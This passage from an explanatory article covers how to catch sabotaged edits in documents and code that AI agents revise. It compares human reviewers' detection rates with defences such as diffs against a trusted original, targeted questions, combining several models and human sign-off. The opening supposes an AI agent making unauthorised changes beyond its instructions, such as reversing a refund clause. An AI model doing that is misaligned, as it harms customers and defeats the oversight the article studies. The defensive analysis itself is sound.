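A reversed refund clause harms the customer and needs correcting whether it was a mistake or sabotage, but the cause affects what the company should do next. If staff assume that the AI made a mistake, they may correct the clause and never look for other reversed clauses. It would be safer to compare each change with the instruction that led to it. If somebody asked a model to update an address and the payment clause changed too, the change to the payment clause is unauthorised, whether or not anyone intended it.

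### How well people do

People often miss altered text too. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, AI agents replaced the name, address and account details in 47 genuine financial documents to create packages for three fictitious loan applicants. Three experienced loan reviewers each checked one package without being told that the files were forged, though their task included reporting doubts about authenticity.

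The reviewers returned 132 judgements and marked 115 of the files as clear. They gave a reason that traced back to a real edit in only 14 judgements (10.6%), and each time the reason was that numbers didn't match. They reported the mismatch in 9 of the 23 cases where it was within one file and in 5 of the 78 where it was only between files. They gave no valid reason for doubting any of the 31 files without a mismatch.

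Some reviewers in this study also thought parts of a page looked cropped or edited, but the genuine statements had the same features, so the reviewers found no forgeries by looking for visual flaws. They found a few by comparing one number with another.

The 10.6% is a weak estimate of how well loan staff do in general. The study had only three reviewers, and all the documents came from one person. No package contained genuine files, so the study can't measure false alarms. The job paid $25 or $30 and was advertised as taking one to three hours, or roughly one to four minutes per file. The researchers work for a company that sells fraud detection.

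Research on "semantic illusions" suggests why readers miss a changed word. Many people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", although they know that the story is about Noah. In the first experiment in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020), 98 students answered 40 questions, half of which contained a wrong name or term. The students were told that some questions had no answer, and they could always choose "can't say". They answered 49% of the faulty questions as if the questions were correct. They chose "can't say" for 39% of the faulty questions and 11% of the normal ones.

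Some of the students may not have known the right name, but in the original 1980s experiments by Erickson and Mattson, which Speckmann and Unkelbach summarise, people missed the error in about half of the faulty questions even when they knew the right name. The effect disappeared when the wrong name had nothing to do with the story, as in "Nixon took two animals of each kind on the Ark". One explanation is that readers check only whether a sentence roughly matches what they remember. "May" fits an insurance clause about as well as "must" does, so such a check could miss that edit, though these experiments used trivia questions and not contracts. Paying people for correct answers reduced the effect only slightly, so carelessness is probably not the main cause.

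Doctors reviewing AI drafts show a similar pattern. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed draft replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not properly address the errors. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

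Human review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Part of the difference may be that clinicians can check notes of their own consultations against memory, which a lawyer seeing a contract for the first time can't do.

Comparable recent figures for lawyers and programmers seem to be lacking, so it is unclear how much their training would help.

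### Which defences have evidence behind them?

| Defence | Evidence from measurement or experience | What people only argue |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted original and full change history | The 2003 Linux case, but no controlled trial | The original will stay safe, and people will act on an unexplained change |
| Mechanical diff first | An exact comparison finds every difference, while models miss some | It saves reviewers time and catches more sabotage in practice |
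| Closed question about each change | Specific checks find more errors in medical notes and research papers | The gain carries over to contracts |
| Several different models | They find more planted errors together than any one does alone | The extra false alarms are manageable |
| Running tests | They confirm faults in code, and running calculations finds more numerical errors | They will cover the fault that a saboteur chose |
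| Human sign-off on obligations and permissions | Mixed results for human review in general | People will be more careful if they see only the changes that matter |

The case for a trusted original is mostly logical, since an exact comparison with it can't miss a change. The practical difficulty is storing the original where the people and AI agents who edit the working copy can't alter it.

A change history adds information that the text doesn't contain. In the Linux case, every change to the master code came with a pointer to the record of its approval, according to Freedom to Tinker. The two malicious lines had no such pointer and didn't appear in the master copy. Typing `=` instead of `==` is a common slip, and some readers of the article suggested that a tired developer had skipped the approval process. Others replied that the public copy was generated automatically from the master,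 so no developer had a legitimate reason to add code to it directly. The way the change got in was better evidence of intent than the change itself. However, a change history can't expose a harmful change that somebody with authority approved.

Running a diff before AI review also raises the share of flagged documents that were actually sabotaged, because it rules out the unchanged ones. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 documents have had legitimate edits and another 10 have been sabotaged. The diff clears the other 7,990 with certainty. If a model with the same recall and false-alarm rate as before then reviews the remaining 2,010, it flags 9 altered documents and 100 clean ones, so precision rises from 1.8% to 8.3%. The model might also do better because it only has to judge the changed passages, but no study seems to have measured the whole procedure on contracts.

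The next defence is to ask a closed question about each change, such as "Can the customer still demand a refund?", instead of asking whether anything looks wrong. The most direct evidence for this comes from the list-then-check method for medical notes. Zubeldia and colleagues add evidence from research papers, on which they ran the coding agent Claude Code with the same model and tools but two prompts. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, it found 28.8% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 34.4% in machine-learning papers. With detailed instructions on what to check, it found 61.0% and 73.3%.

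Software should also enforce the checks instead of leaving them to the model. Skepthical had to read the papers that a manuscript cited, while Claude Code could download them but never did. On astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors and Claude Code found 26.7%. On machine-learning papers, enforcement brought no clear benefit, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature in training. A company's own contracts are more like the astrophysics papers, since a model can't have learned their terms in training. The review software could therefore keep a review from finishing until the model has answered the question for every change in the diff and quoted both versions.

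Combining different models finds more planted errors than using one. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, the best single model, GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of them, and six models together found 83.3%. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of the eleven systems found 71, and all eleven together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

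Both studies counted an error as found if any system reported it, and neither measured precision. Litvak's eleven systems made 3,641 comments (about 364 per paper), including duplicates, and somebody would have to pick out the 93 useful ones.

The rule for combining the answers therefore matters. The table uses the same 10,000 documents and assumes two reviewers that make mistakes independently, each with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate.

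| Rule | Altered documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| Flag if either reviewer does | 9.9 | about 974 | 1.0% |
| Flag only if both do | 8.1 | about 25 | 24% |

Requiring models to agree before flagging a document removes most of the false alarms but loses about one altered document in ten, so it suits a large archive. Accepting a flag from any one model suits a few critical documents that people will check closely anyway. Both rules would help less with real models, because they read the same text and tend to make some of the same mistakes.

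Running tests is the strongest way to confirm a suspected fault in code, as long as the expected behaviour isn't taken from the altered line. Calculations can also help with documents. Zubeldia and colleagues found that, with the same model and detailed instructions, the ability to run scripts raised detection in astrophysics papers from 79.1% to 91.1% for numerical errors and from 55.0% to 71.4% for mathematical ones. It made no significant difference on machine-learning papers. A script could check that a contract's instalments add up to its price, but it can't determine whether a refund was meant to be compulsory.

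Human sign-off on changes to obligations and permissions has the least direct evidence. The loan and medical studies suggest that a signature at the end of a long review adds little protection. The argument for sign-off is that a person can review five changes carefully, but not five hundred. Erickson and Mattson's experiments offer some support. When they moved the wrong name to the start of the sentence and asked whether the statement was true, people missed the error 26.5% of the time instead of 52.3%. Showing a lawyer the old and new wording of one clause should focus attention similarly.

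One human reader may not be enough. McVoy missed what the malicious Linux lines did until another reader pointed it out. A simple program could send two people every change that touches a modal verb, a negation, an exception, a party, an amount or a definition, so that no model decides which changes they see. Each person could write down what each party gains or loses before seeing the model's opinion, since a confident "no concerns" might make them read less closely.
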